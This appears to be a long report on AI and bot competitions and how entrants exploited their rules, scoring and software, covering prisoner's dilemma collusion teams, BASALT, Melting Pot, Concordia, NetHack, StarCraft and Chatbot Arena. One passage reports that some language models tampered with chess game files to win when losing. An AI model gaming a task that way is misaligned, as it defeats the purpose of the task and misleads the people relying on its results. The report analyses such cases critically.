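Entrants received recordings of people doing each task and a baseline that imitated them. They could use any method, including hand-written rules, as long as they did not extract hidden information from the game. This was nearly the opposite of MineRL Diamond's approach. The organisers reasoned that nobody restricts how people build AI systems in the real world. They hoped that counting four such different tasks equally would make general methods more attractive than hand-coding a solution to each.

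Entrants could also ask for live human feedback during training. When the organisers retrained the leading entries, they offered up to ten hours of feedback from people they had hired. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they received barely any questions about the rules.

### How pairs of videos become a score

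For each comparison, a judge read the task description, watched two entries attempt it in the same Minecraft world, and chose the better attempt or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, turned thousands of these judgments into scores.

TrueSkill gives each entry a score and an uncertainty *s*, usually starting at 25 and 8.3. Leaving draws aside, the winner of a comparison gains

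(*s*² / *c*) × *v*

points, and the loser loses points by the same formula with its own *s*. Here *c* combines the uncertainty of both entries with the ordinary luck in any one comparison. The factor *v* is larger when the result is more surprising. Suppose A beats B, and then C, which is new, beats A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| A beats B | 29.2 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
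| C beats A | 25.0 | 20.8 | 30.7 |

A gained 4.2 points for beating B, which had an equal score. C gained 5.7 for beating A because A had the higher score, which raised *v* from 0.80 to 1.02. A lost only 4.2 because its earlier result had reduced its uncertainty to 7.2. C now ranks far above B, although no judge has compared them. A draw moves unequal scores closer together and leaves equal scores unchanged.

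The organisers scored entries separately on each task, then put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the task's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the entries' scores were spread. If the standard deviation was below 1, they divided by 1 instead, so that tiny differences between similar entries would not count for much. An entry's final score was its average over the four tasks. These scores don't show how often an entry completed a task, and they only compare entries within one year's contest, so a 0.5 in 2021 may not represent the same performance as a 0.5 in 2022.

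### KAIROS and the waterfall

About 300 people registered for the 2021 contest. They made 271 submissions, less than a quarter as many as MineRL Diamond received that year. Only ten teams entered all four tasks.

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
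| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS, a team that included researchers from a US Army laboratory, combined trained and hand-written parts. It trained one network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise features such as caves, animals and water. Another network imitated how people walked around. Hand-written code did most of the other work, including deciding when to move to the next step, estimating the agent's position, and ending the cave task once the image network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

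The waterfall task accounted for KAIROS's whole lead. On the other three tasks together it was slightly below average, and it was barely better than the baseline at finding caves. Hand-written steps may have helped so much with waterfalls because a programmer can program the entry to pour the water. According to the proposal, the baseline learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. The restricted entries in MineRL Diamond had similar trouble with the wooden pickaxe.

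Obsidian relied entirely on imitation and used much the same method for every task. It combined a network that had a memory with IQ-Learn, which infers from recordings how valuable each action is in each situation. The memory let it learn to stay near a new waterfall and finish, while similar programs without a memory wandered off.

The team NotYourRL came closest to using the human feedback the contest was named for. They trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, planning to use its predictions as a reward. They ran out of time to collect human judgements, so they generated preferences by rule, ranking human play above the program's play, the program's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on its reward did not visibly improve behaviour, so the team submitted a program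 trained only by imitation.

None of the top teams used live human feedback. They did learn from people in the organisers' broad sense, which includes learning from recordings, but so had entrants to MineRL Diamond. Only 0.12 points separated first from third, and Shah and colleagues think another round of judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three. The evidence that all three methods beat the baseline is much better than the evidence for their order, because there was a large gap between them and everyone else.

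### Why the public leaderboard misled entrants

Paid judging cost about $100 per submission, so the organisers saved it for the end. During the contest, a public leaderboard relied on comparisons by volunteers and entrants. The organisers originally planned to require entrants to judge other entries with each new submission, and they also held a prize lottery for people who supplied comparisons.

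The organizers still didn't get enough useful judgements. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80% of the 2021 judgements were draws, which give little information about which entry is better. Even the final ranking took thousands of comparisons to settle, and its order was completely different from the public leaderboard's. An entrant who kept whichever version ranked higher on the leaderboard might well have kept the worse one.

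This was especially harmful because the tasks had no reward that entrants could check for themselves. BASALT teams had to watch videos to judge their programs, whereas MineRL Diamond teams could run theirs overnight and count the points. Shah and colleagues suspect that this difficulty, along with the leaderboard, put people off, and they recommend that future organisers make the leaderboard accurate or remove it.

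### The same tasks with a stronger starting point

The 2022 edition kept the four tasks but focused on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Entrants could start from VPT, the model trained on online videos of Minecraft, so their programs could already move around the game. The organisers also added an easier introductory track. Submissions rose to 504, and the number of teams rose from 37 to 63. The number of teams that went beyond the baseline hardly increased, so most of the growth probably came from less experienced entrants.

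| Entry | Place | Average | Research-prize votes | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | Scripts, image detectors and VPT |
| UniTeam | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | Copying actions from similar moments in the recordings |
| voggite | 3 | 0.06 | 0 | Imitation with hand-written adjustments |
| Baseline | | −0.32 | | Imitation |
| KAIROS | 9 | −0.36 | 1 | Imitation and people's comparisons |
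| KABasalt | 11 | −0.38 | 2 | Imitation and people's comparisons |
| Two expert humans | | 2.17 and 2.43 | | |

GoUp, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase, split every task into parts it could script and parts that needed machine learning. A fine-tuned VPT walked around while other networks, trained on over 25,000 images the team had labelled, looked for the target. To build a house, the program looked for flat ground, levelled it if necessary, and ran scripts for the pillars, walls and door. Nobody had made much progress on the house task in 2021. GoUp now scored 1.11 on it, and no other team scored above 0.04.

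GoUp's scores on the four tasks average 0.73, which put it well ahead of the other entries but a long way behind people, particularly with animal pens, where it scored 0.28 and both humans scored about 2.5. The text of Milani and colleagues' report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which would make it almost as good as the weaker human. This appears to be a mistake, because the four scores add up to 2.91 and the published human scores are also averages.

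At each point, UniTeam's method looked up the most similar moment in the human recordings and copied what the person did next, with no scripts for particular tasks. It looked again after 128 steps, or sooner if its situation had drifted too far from the recording. UniTeam was the only team to beat GoUp on any task, scoring 0.56 to 0.31 at finding caves, the only task that involves no building. Like KAIROS the year before, voggite had to deal with rare but important actions. It gave them extra weight in training, then added code that changed the program's behaviour after one of them, for instance making it climb down the mountain after pouring the water.

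Judging improved as well. The organisers used an online marketplace to recruit 65 people who passed a quiz on Minecraft, and required a written reason for every choice. They discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. Depending on the task, 27% to 44% of these were draws. Milani and colleagues caution that the change of judges may explain the drop in draws from 80%. The entries may also have been easier to tell apart, since the field included two expert humans and a program that pressed keys at random.

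### Intent and metric

Because humans judged the entries, the organisers did not have to define a beautiful waterfall. The judges were not asked whether an entry had learned to make one or was following a script, and they could not have told. The ranking therefore measured how well entries did the tasks, although the organisers mainly wanted to encourage research on learning from feedback.

Milani and colleagues think entrants to this kind of contest can usually find a way to rank high without really following its intent. MineRL Diamond addressed this with strict rules, which take a lot of work to explain and enforce. BASALT allowed everything and gave separate prizes for research. In 2022, five advisers each read about the methods, watched videos, and awarded $1,000 to one team. They tended to prefer elegant and ambitious ideas, even when the scores were low.

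KAIROS's results illustrate the tension. It won in 2021 with a largely hand-engineered system. In 2022, much the same group tried to follow the contest's intent. They had people compare videos of the program during training, learned a reward from those comparisons, and combined it with imitation. The approach won a research prize but finished ninth, just below the baseline the organisers had provided. KABasalt also planned to learn a reward from people's comparisons, and spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing training software. It came last of the 11 ranked teams.

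A contest with a deadline favours whatever works soonest, and in BASALT that was usually imitation plus some hand-written code. The teams had four months and a limited budget to make reinforcement learning work with a large new model, and a script that builds a wall is much quicker to get right. These results therefore do not show that learning from comparisons is a poor method.

Research prizes let the organisers recognise work that the ranking penalised. It is less clear whether they changed what anyone attempted. The top prize was $7,000, and UniTeam won research votes with a method that also came second in the ranking, so it lost nothing by being original. Milani and colleagues treat the balance between research and ranking prizes as something organisers can adjust. They also suggest supplying several different baselines, because entrants tend to build on whatever code they receive. In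 2021, only about five teams did anything other than modify or extend the imitation baseline.

The human judgements were themselves a proxy. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in the proposal that judges might overlook important things or give too much weight to trivial ones. They didn't consider this a major problem for the contest, since entrants were supposed to aim at what judges would prefer, but they said it would matter in real applications.

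### Melting Pot

The next two contests were about cooperation. The Melting Pot contest of 2023, organised by researchers at MIT, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and elsewhere, tested whether programs could cooperate with unfamiliar programs. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, one of its aims was to build consensus on how to measure cooperation.

Entries played in four simple two-dimensional worlds. In one, called Clean Up, players earn reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. In another, players claim territory and can remove one another from the game. The organisers filled each world with copies of the entry and "background" players, which they had trained to behave in particular ways, such as always cooperating or retaliating when betrayed. The copies were sometimes in the majority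 and sometimes in the minority.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the organisers ranked entries only by the average reward of each entry's own copies, with a score of 1 matching their best baseline. Teams practised on 22 public combinations of world and players. They could then revise their entries after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden combinations. The final ranking used all 51. Of the 23 teams that reached the final, eight beat the best baseline.

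The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules by hand for each world. Much of the code helped its agent recognise copies of itself. In the territory world, each copy began by turning round and firing a beam that claims walls. A neighbour that did not had to be a background player. Copies that met later fired the beam once to identify themselves, and because there were only eight other players, anyone who fired more than eight times was an outsider. In Clean Up, the copies lined up along a wall and, at step 35, divided the cleaning and eating between them.

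Copies of an entry could cooperate with each other and treat everyone else as an obstacle. In one video, two copies kill the only background player and then share the territory. In another, copies get a background player to clean the river while they eat the apples. Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high scores often left the background players badly off, especially when the entries used hand-written rules. One team that used learning and did not win also thought the ideal strategy for the prisoner's dilemma world was to cooperate with copies and betray everyone else, but it trained pure cooperators because its program couldn't reliably distinguish copies from other players.

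The organisers had assumed that entrants would use reinforcement learning, and that programs trained this way would not exploit the difference between copies and strangers. They had not planned for hand-written entries. They also regretted averaging scores across the worlds, since the top two teams did extremely well in a few and badly in others. KAIROS had won BASALT similarly, with an outstanding result on one task. For future contests, the organisers would consider measuring how the other players fared.

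Tešić, Zhao and colleagues later reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* (2025). They labelled each test by the kinds of cooperation it seemed to require and estimated each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores. Top entries were more likely to do well in tests that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be more cooperative. Although these estimates depend on labels that the researchers want to refine, they agree with what the videos show.

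### Concordia

In 2024 many of the same organisers ran a successor, the Concordia contest, which used language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* lists building a research community as the primary goal and finding out which designs lead to more cooperation as a secondary one.

Entries played characters in five kinds of text-only story: haggling over fruit, arranging to meet friends at a pub, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing social games on a reality show. Each entry wrote what its character wanted to do, and a "game master", also run by a language model, decided what happened. Every entry had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams could not win by paying for a better one. Entrants wrote only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as storing memories and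 prompting the model with questions before it acted.

The organisers again ranked each entry by its own success, but this time they tried to choose situations in which a character could do well only by finding a deal that also benefited others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, entries averaged 0.426 in the hidden tests. Only five clearly beat a baseline that reasoned about its options. Entries scored lower in stories that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour.

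The winner, by Taehun Cha, looked for common ground between the other characters while tracking its own expected profit. It had placed fourth in the hidden tests, which the organisers scored with Elo, the rating system from chess. First and fifth place were 26 points apart, so by the usual formula the leader would beat the fifth-placed entry about 54% of the time.

In the final, the top five entries and the baseline played one another. Megamind, the previous leader, came last by Elo, below the baseline. It worked by picking a personality to suit its opponents. Three other ranking methods, applied to the same results, placed it fourth of six. Either its earlier first place was partly luck, or its method suited the organisers' characters better than it suited other entries.

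Some Concordia entrants tried to recognise copies of their own program, as the Melting Pot winners had. Sherlock, which switched strategy depending on whether it detected potential colluders, placed 23rd in the hidden tests. Secret AIgent, which looked for clones to cooperate with, placed 20th. The tactic may have been less useful in the new situations, but the model may also have been too weak to carry it out. Entrants often found that their characters said one thing and then did another.

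Several teams also scored much higher on the public stories than on the hidden ones, so they had probably tailored their code to the public ones. Smith and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the low average is due to the limits of language models. Gemma 2 was small even for 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models cooperate.

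## How often did entrants exploit the rules, the scoring or the game software?

Nobody knows how often entrants exploited the rules, scoring or software, because most contests had no reliable way to find out. In the documented cases, some entrants took advantage of the rules on who could enter and how many times, while others played to the scoring formula, relied on bugs, or did not hand over their code. Copies of a program won the Melting Pot contest by recognising one another, a trick that had already decided the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest.

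### Southampton's helpers

That contest was a round robin of 223 programs. In each round of a game, a program earned points as follows:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Program betrays | 5 | 1 |

Researchers could enter more than one program, and *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that the Southampton team entered 60. The programs opened each game with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves. When two of them recognised each other, one became the leader ("master") and betrayed in every round, while the other became the helper ("slave") and kept cooperating. The leader therefore earned 5 points a round and the helper none. Helpers betrayed everybody else to hold down rivals' scores. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its helpers finished at the bottom.

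Recognition was harder in the noisy version of the contest, where some moves came out wrong. The team's own account, by Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, treats this as a problem of sending a message over a bad line. Suppose each move goes wrong with probability γ. If two programs each signal with *L* moves, they recognise each other only if all 2*L* moves come out right, which has the probability

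(1 − γ)^(2*L*)

If each move has a 10% chance of error, two players who each signal with seven moves have only a 23% chance of both signals getting through intact. A shorter signal gets through more often, but an outsider is more likely to play it by chance.

The team used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant moves so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Its 2004 code still took seven moves but tolerated one error by each player, which raised the chance of recognition to 72%. It also raised the chance of mistaking an outsider for a teammate from one in 64 to about one in eight. For 2005, the team used a 15-move code that tolerated three errors by each player, which raised recognition to 89% and halved the number of mistaken identities.

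### How many helpers did the winner need?

A simple model gives a rough answer. It assumes that there is no noise, that the opening signals cost nothing, and that outsiders cooperate with one another but betray anyone who betrays them. Suppose a leader has *k* helpers among its *n* opponents and betrays all the outsiders. It earns 5 points a round from each helper and 1 from each outsider, for an average of

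(5*k* + (*n* − *k*)) / *n* = 1 + 4*k*/*n*

An outsider earns 1 point from each helper and 3 from each of the others, for an average of about

(*k* + 3(*n* − *k*)) / *n* = 3 − 2*k*/*n*

The leader's average is higher only if *k* is more than *n*/3. With 222 opponents, the leader would need more than 74 helpers, but a team of 60 has at most 59. In this model, Southampton would have lost, with an average of about 2.1 points to 2.5.

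Either the outsiders were less cooperative than in the model, or the leader did not betray them. Rogers and colleagues say that their leader played tit-for-tat with outsiders, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. It would therefore earn 3 points a round from a cooperative outsider instead of 1, and its average would be 3 + 2*k*/*n*, which is higher than the outsiders' average even with one helper. This fits the team's comment to Grossman that it had entered far too many programs and would have won with about 20.

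The size of the team is also uncertain. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, count 112 Southampton programs but aren't sure that all of them worked as one group. The two were rival entrants, but the Southampton researchers later described four teams of 28, which gives the same total. The table compares these possibilities with the published scores for the version without noise, converted to points per round assuming 200 rounds per game.

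| Assumption | Leader | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 59 helpers; leader betrays outsiders | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 59 helpers; leader plays tit-for-tat with outsiders | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 27 helpers, plus 84 programs from other Southampton teams that betray both leader and outsiders; leader plays tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Actual scores | 2.6 | 2.3 (best outsider) |

The third row is closest to what happened. The winner probably had a few dozen real helpers, while the rest of Southampton's programs lowered everyone's scores, including the winner's. The match is only approximate because real outsiders did not all cooperate with one another.

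### Copycats and a false name

Slany and Kienreich had the same idea in 2004, entering a leader, later called the Godfather, that exploited helpers called Hitmen. They also submitted a separate team of more than 10,000 numbered clones, having taken an organiser's email as permission. The organisers let one clone take part. Slany and Kienreich estimated that another 100 helpers would have put their leader 43% ahead of Southampton's best program.

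They also entered some helpers under the name of an invented Romanian student. They sent the email from a free account in Romania and added typing mistakes to make it look authentic. The organisers apparently did not notice, and a program from this secret group came fifth in one of the 2005 contests.

For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and several entrants submitted all 20. Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance in the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competition*, found three teams in the noisy contest that each had one leader and 19 helpers. Two of the leaders, including Southampton's, came first and second. The third, the Godfather, did poorly in that contest but won the one without noise.

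Au's own program, which tried to distinguish deliberate betrayals from noise, came third in the noisy contest. Au then recalculated the scores without some of the helpers. Au's program overtook the second-placed leader once three helpers were removed from each team, and overtook Southampton's once nine were removed. The cap of 20 was therefore too high to stop helpers from deciding the result. Au had also entered 20 programs, and a similar test showed that removing them lowered most other entrants' scores, so these programs had not been hurting rivals the way the helpers did.

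The organisers also ran a contest in 2005 that allowed only one program per team. Slany and Kienreich came second and at first suspected the winner, APavlov, of having secret helpers, because two of the lowest-ranked programs kept cooperating while it betrayed them. But the same two programs had also cooperated with Slany and Kienreich's entry, and the pair knew they had not arranged this. Both top programs had a routine for repairing misunderstandings, and its moves had apparently triggered the cooperation by accident.

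Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general method can always tell from the code of two programs whether one will end up exploiting the other in this way. Such a method could also determine whether any given program ever stops running, and Alan Turing showed that no method can do that. The proof matters less in a real contest, where games are short and organisers can run the programs and look at the moves. But as the APavlov case shows, they can't tell from the moves whether anyone intended to collude.

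### Private entries in a chatbot ranking

Entering many times can help even if the entries never play each other, because the entrant can keep the best result. This became an issue for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the scores they wanted. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

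Some of the benefit of entering many versions is luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, while the score of a single version would have an expected error of zero.

The study also argued that the large companies received far more data from the site's users and could use it to tune their models to the ranking. The site's operators disputed several of the study's figures. They replied that any developer could test models before release, and that finding out which version people prefer is a reasonable use of such tests.

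Both sides have a point. If the versions really differ, choosing the one voters like best improves the product, at least by the voters' standards. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would also remove the part of its lead that came from luck. But readers of the leaderboard could not tell whether a score came from one attempt or the best of 27. They also needed to know which model the score belonged to. The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released for download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

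### Playing for the median in NetHack

The prisoner's dilemma teams relied on the entry rules. Entrants to the NetHack Challenge instead adapted to the median score that decided the ranking. A median ignores how good a program's best games are. Here are two imaginary programs that play five games each:

| Approach | Scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the surface | 4,000; 4,500; 5,000; 5,500; 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
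| Go deeper | 1,500; 2,500; 4,000; 15,000; 40,000 | 4,000 | 12,600 |

The cautious program ranks higher, although the other one comes much closer to the point of NetHack. Programs had to play both weak and strong characters, so the best way to raise the median was often to help the weak ones survive.

Hambro and colleagues analysed the recorded games of the eight finalists and found signs of two tactics. Some programs kept their characters on the first level, where the monsters are less dangerous. Others deliberately ended a game once their score passed a certain point. Further points in that game would not have raised the median, and programs had to play 4,096 games in about a day, or one every 21 seconds. The best neural entry seems to have used both tactics. But food runs out near the surface, and many characters died after fainting from hunger.

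None of this broke a rule. The organisers had published the formula, and entrants did what it rewarded, much as BASALT's entrants wrote scripts for tasks that were meant to encourage learning. Ranking entrants first by games won would have favoured ambitious programs, but no program was good enough to win a game.

In-game score was also an imperfect measure of progress. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests could count achievements along the way, as one tournament for human players does.

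### Bugs and leaked information

Hambro and colleagues note that earlier NetHack bots often got further by exploiting bugs or weaknesses that the game's developers have since removed. Those bots were not part of the 2021 challenge, so they are not evidence of cheating in it. But their results are hard to compare with newer ones, because a bot that used a bug to get deeper into the dungeon may not have been any better at playing NetHack.

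The challenge strongly protected against tampering by running each entry on one machine and the game and scorekeeping on another. The two machines exchanged only observations and actions, so an entry could not edit its own score, though it could still exploit a bug in the game.

StarCraft organisers had to decide which bugs counted as part of the game, since human players have used some of them for years. The rules of AIST (2018), a smaller StarCraft tournament, allow nine named tricks, such as stacking flying units on top of one another, and forbid all others. They also ban some advantages that only a program could have. The software that connects bots to the game gives each unit and player an identification number, and a bot could use these to work out where its opponent had started or whether an early rush was coming, which a person would have to send a scout to learn.

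Such lists can omit known bugs. Scott (2021), in *the sunken range bug and AIIDE 2021*, describes a bug that sometimes lets a Zerg defensive building hit an enemy beyond its range. Professional players use it as a standard defence against an early attack with towers, and Scott had programmed Steamhammer to do the same. Scott then noticed that the bug was not on the AIIDE list of permitted bugs and asked the organiser, Churchill, about it. Churchill changed his mind more than once before ruling that bots could trigger the bug by accident but could not contain code that used it intentionally.

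Scott pointed out that this would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to search thousands of replays for the bug and then read the code to see whether the bot had used it on purpose. Organisers would have to depend on other entrants to report it. Scott also noted that SSCAIT had the same rule, but did not expect anyone there to object if Steamhammer broke it.

Language models can find such loopholes without a programmer pointing them out. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, told several models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tampered with the game's files when they were losing. Other models did so only after the researchers nudged them towards it.

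This is a clear case of specification gaming, because the models were told to win and tried to do so in a way that made the game meaningless. The test doesn't show how often models would do this in a contest, since the researchers had chosen an opponent that the models could hardly beat fairly and had left the game files accessible. Running the game on a separate machine, as the NetHack organisers did, would have blocked this method.

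### What source code can reveal

StarCraft organisers relied mainly on published code to deter cheating because, as Čertický and colleagues note, nobody could watch thousands of games. The 2011 rules of the StarCraft AI Competition also let the organisers reject code that was deliberately hard to read. The organisers' examples were misleading variable names and a bot whose whole strategy was hidden in a ten-megabyte table of numbers.

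That second example would be a problem today, because a trained neural network is also a large table of numbers that people can't easily read. A trained bot's published source code may show how the network learned but not what it will do. MineRL's organisers dealt with this by themselves retraining the finalists' programs.

In 2015, the CIG contest stopped requiring open source code and began to allow several entries from the same author. Churchill recalls that the second change was controversial, because an author's bot could deliberately lose to another by the same author or pass it information about earlier games. Each of the 14 bots had 13 opponents, so a bot that won all its games against one of them, instead of its usual half, would raise its overall win rate by nearly four percentage points. For comparison, less than one point separated first place from second at AIIDE that year.

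Churchill reports that nobody detected any collusion in the 2015 contest. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the people looking for it weren't guaranteed to be able to read the code, and a bot that loses on purpose can look just like one that plays badly.

By 2017 CIG required source code again and allowed only one entry from each affiliation, or from each lab within it. After the organisers published that year's official results, somebody noticed that the source code for a bot called BigEyes was missing. The author could not supply it, and the organisers disqualified the bot in May 2018. They said it was too late to change the published ranking, so BigEyes still appears in it. Without the code, nobody could check whether BigEyes had cheated.

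### The known incidents

The table lists the main documented cases, including some that broke no rule.

| Contest and edition | What happened | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2004 | Southampton's helpers fed points to their leaders | The team explained it | Result stood; limit of 20 entries the next year |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2004 and 2005 | Rivals entered helpers under a false name | They described it afterwards | None at the time |
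| Prisoner's dilemma, 2005 | Three leaders had 19 helpers each | A competitor analysed the scores | Result stood |
| StarCraft, CIG 2017 | BigEyes had no source code on file | Someone noticed after the results | Disqualified; ranking left unchanged |
| MineRL Diamond, 2020 | The team in first place broke the rules | Not published | Disqualified |
| NetHack, 2021 | Programs stayed on safe levels or ended games early | The organisers analysed recorded games | Result stood; organisers called for a new measure |
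| StarCraft, AIIDE 2021 | Steamhammer had code to exploit a bug | Its author asked about it | Organiser banned intentional use |
| Melting Pot, 2023 | The winner's copies recognised one another and exploited other players | The organisers studied the entries | Result stood |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Meta tested 27 versions privately | Outside researchers analysed the ranking | Operators defended private testing |

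The true rate of exploitation can't be calculated from this list. In three of the nine cases, the entrants revealed what they had done. Most of the others were discovered because somebody had access to detailed results, recordings or code. A contest that publishes only a ranking will appear free of exploitation even if it wasn't.

Openness makes exploits easier to find, but it probably also discourages people from trying them. A low count may therefore mean that the rules worked if the contest was open, or only that nobody could look if it was closed. This means we can't tell much about which entrants were more honest by comparing counts from open and closed contests.

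Even within one well-documented contest, the rate depends on whether one counts participants or programs. In the 2005 noisy prisoner's dilemma contest, Au identified three of the 36 participants, or 8%, as having entered teams of programs. Those teams made up 60 of the 157 submitted programs, or 38%, and took the top two places. Both percentages are minimums, because Au did not know what strategies the other entrants had used.

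### When is an exploit a legitimate strategy?

People disagreed about the Southampton result from the start. Lewis presented it as a victory over tit-for-tat. *Tit for Tat*, a 2004 post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued that the team had merely found a clever way to exploit a tournament in which only first place mattered. The helpers lost more points than the leaders gained, so a team that wanted the highest combined score would have done better to play tit-for-tat throughout.

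Several readers disagreed in the comments. Some pointed out that winner-take-all situations, such as elections and wars, are common in real life, and that people do sacrifice themselves for a group. One reader compared the post to dismissing a newly discovered security flaw by saying the attacker cheated.

CITP replied that a team would be really impressive if its members scored higher on average than they would have by playing tit-for-tat. Rogers and colleagues later reported something close to this in their own noisy test tournaments, where a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round and a tit-for-tat program averaged 2.10. Team members did well because they could trust one another and ignore accidental betrayals, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team was betraying tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat averaged only about 2.25 against the same opponents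 when the team was absent.

The approach also raised the research question of whether such teams could survive in a population where successful strategies multiply. The Southampton team told Grossman that its first results were promising. But *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the original version the helpers quickly die out, leaving the leaders with nobody to exploit. It also reports that a modified team could take over a population if programs played only their neighbours on a grid and some leaders turned into helpers in each generation. Graham Kendall, who had organised the 2004 contest, co-wrote the paper.

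Southampton's entry was legitimate and produced useful research. The organisers had invited cooperating programs, and Kendall told Grossman that the rules didn't prohibit the tactic. But Kendall also admitted that the result could not show whether the strategy would beat tit-for-tat under the original rules. An entrant can deserve to win even if the ranking no longer measures what most readers want to know. The NetHack entries that protected their median were similar. The invented Romanian student is much harder to defend, because that entry worked by deceiving the organisers about who was taking part.

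An exploit that human players consider fair may not be fair when programs use it. Scott thought that the StarCraft range bug should probably be legal for bots because it is legal for people, but noted that people may accept it only because no human can exploit it very effectively, whereas a bot with perfect timing might. Scott tentatively proposed allowing the bug until a bot found an unfair way to use it, but not changing the rules so close to the deadline.

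## Does winning a tournament show that a program plays well?

Even when nobody exploits the rules, a final ranking can be hard to interpret. UAlbertaBot came fourth in the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft contest, although it was the only one of 22 bots to win more than half its games against every opponent.

The organisers of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition ranked bots by overall win rate, and each pair played about 90 games. The champion, tscmoo, won 88.5% of its games and UAlbertaBot won 80.2%, although tscmoo lost most of its games against UAlbertaBot. Tscmoo ranked higher because it did better against the other 20 bots. The published totals imply that it won at least 90% of its games against them, while UAlbertaBot won at most 82%.

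Four imaginary entries reproduce the effect:

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| C | 40% | 5% | | 50% | 32% |
| D | 40% | 5% | 50% | | 32% |

Program A narrowly beats every other entry. Program B loses to A but beats the two weak entries by wide margins, so it finishes 17 points ahead. B is the better choice against a random opponent from this field, but A is the better choice against the strongest one. If AIIDE had ranked programs by how many opponents they beat, as one of the two 2006 poker tournaments did, UAlbertaBot would have won by beating all 21 of its opponents.

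### Cycles

In the 2015 contest, one bot did beat all the others, but sometimes no entry does. The top three bots of 2011 formed a cycle, in which Skynet usually beat UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot nearly always beat Aiur, and Aiur usually beat Skynet. The 2006 poker contest also had a cycle. In Littman and Zinkevich's table of results, BluffBot won money from Monash BPP, which won money from Teddy, which won money from BluffBot.

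In a cycle, the champion depends on who else enters. Suppose the three StarCraft bots had played only one another, and somebody had then entered extra copies of one of them. If copies split their games evenly, the 2011 results give these win rates:

| Field | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | Aiur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 62% | 55% | 33% |
| Two copies of Aiur | 53% | 69% | 39% |
| Six copies of Skynet | 53% | 25% | 55% |

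Each bot wins one of these tournaments without any change to its code. Real tournaments contain near-copies because StarCraft entrants build on one another's published bots.

### Opponents from outside the field

A bot can also have a weakness that no opponent in the tournament exploits. Overmind won in 2010 despite its weakness to early attacks, so evidently no opponent that year carried one out well enough to stop it.

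Human experts are good at finding weaknesses like this. After the 2015 contest, Djem5, one of the best Protoss players outside Korea, played three of the top four bots and won all seven games. In one game, tscmoo had put its defensive towers at its second base, so Djem5's soldiers ran past them into the main base and killed the workers. ZZZKBot had come second in the contest with its rush, but Djem5 scouted early, saw the rush coming, built cannons, and won both games in much the same way.

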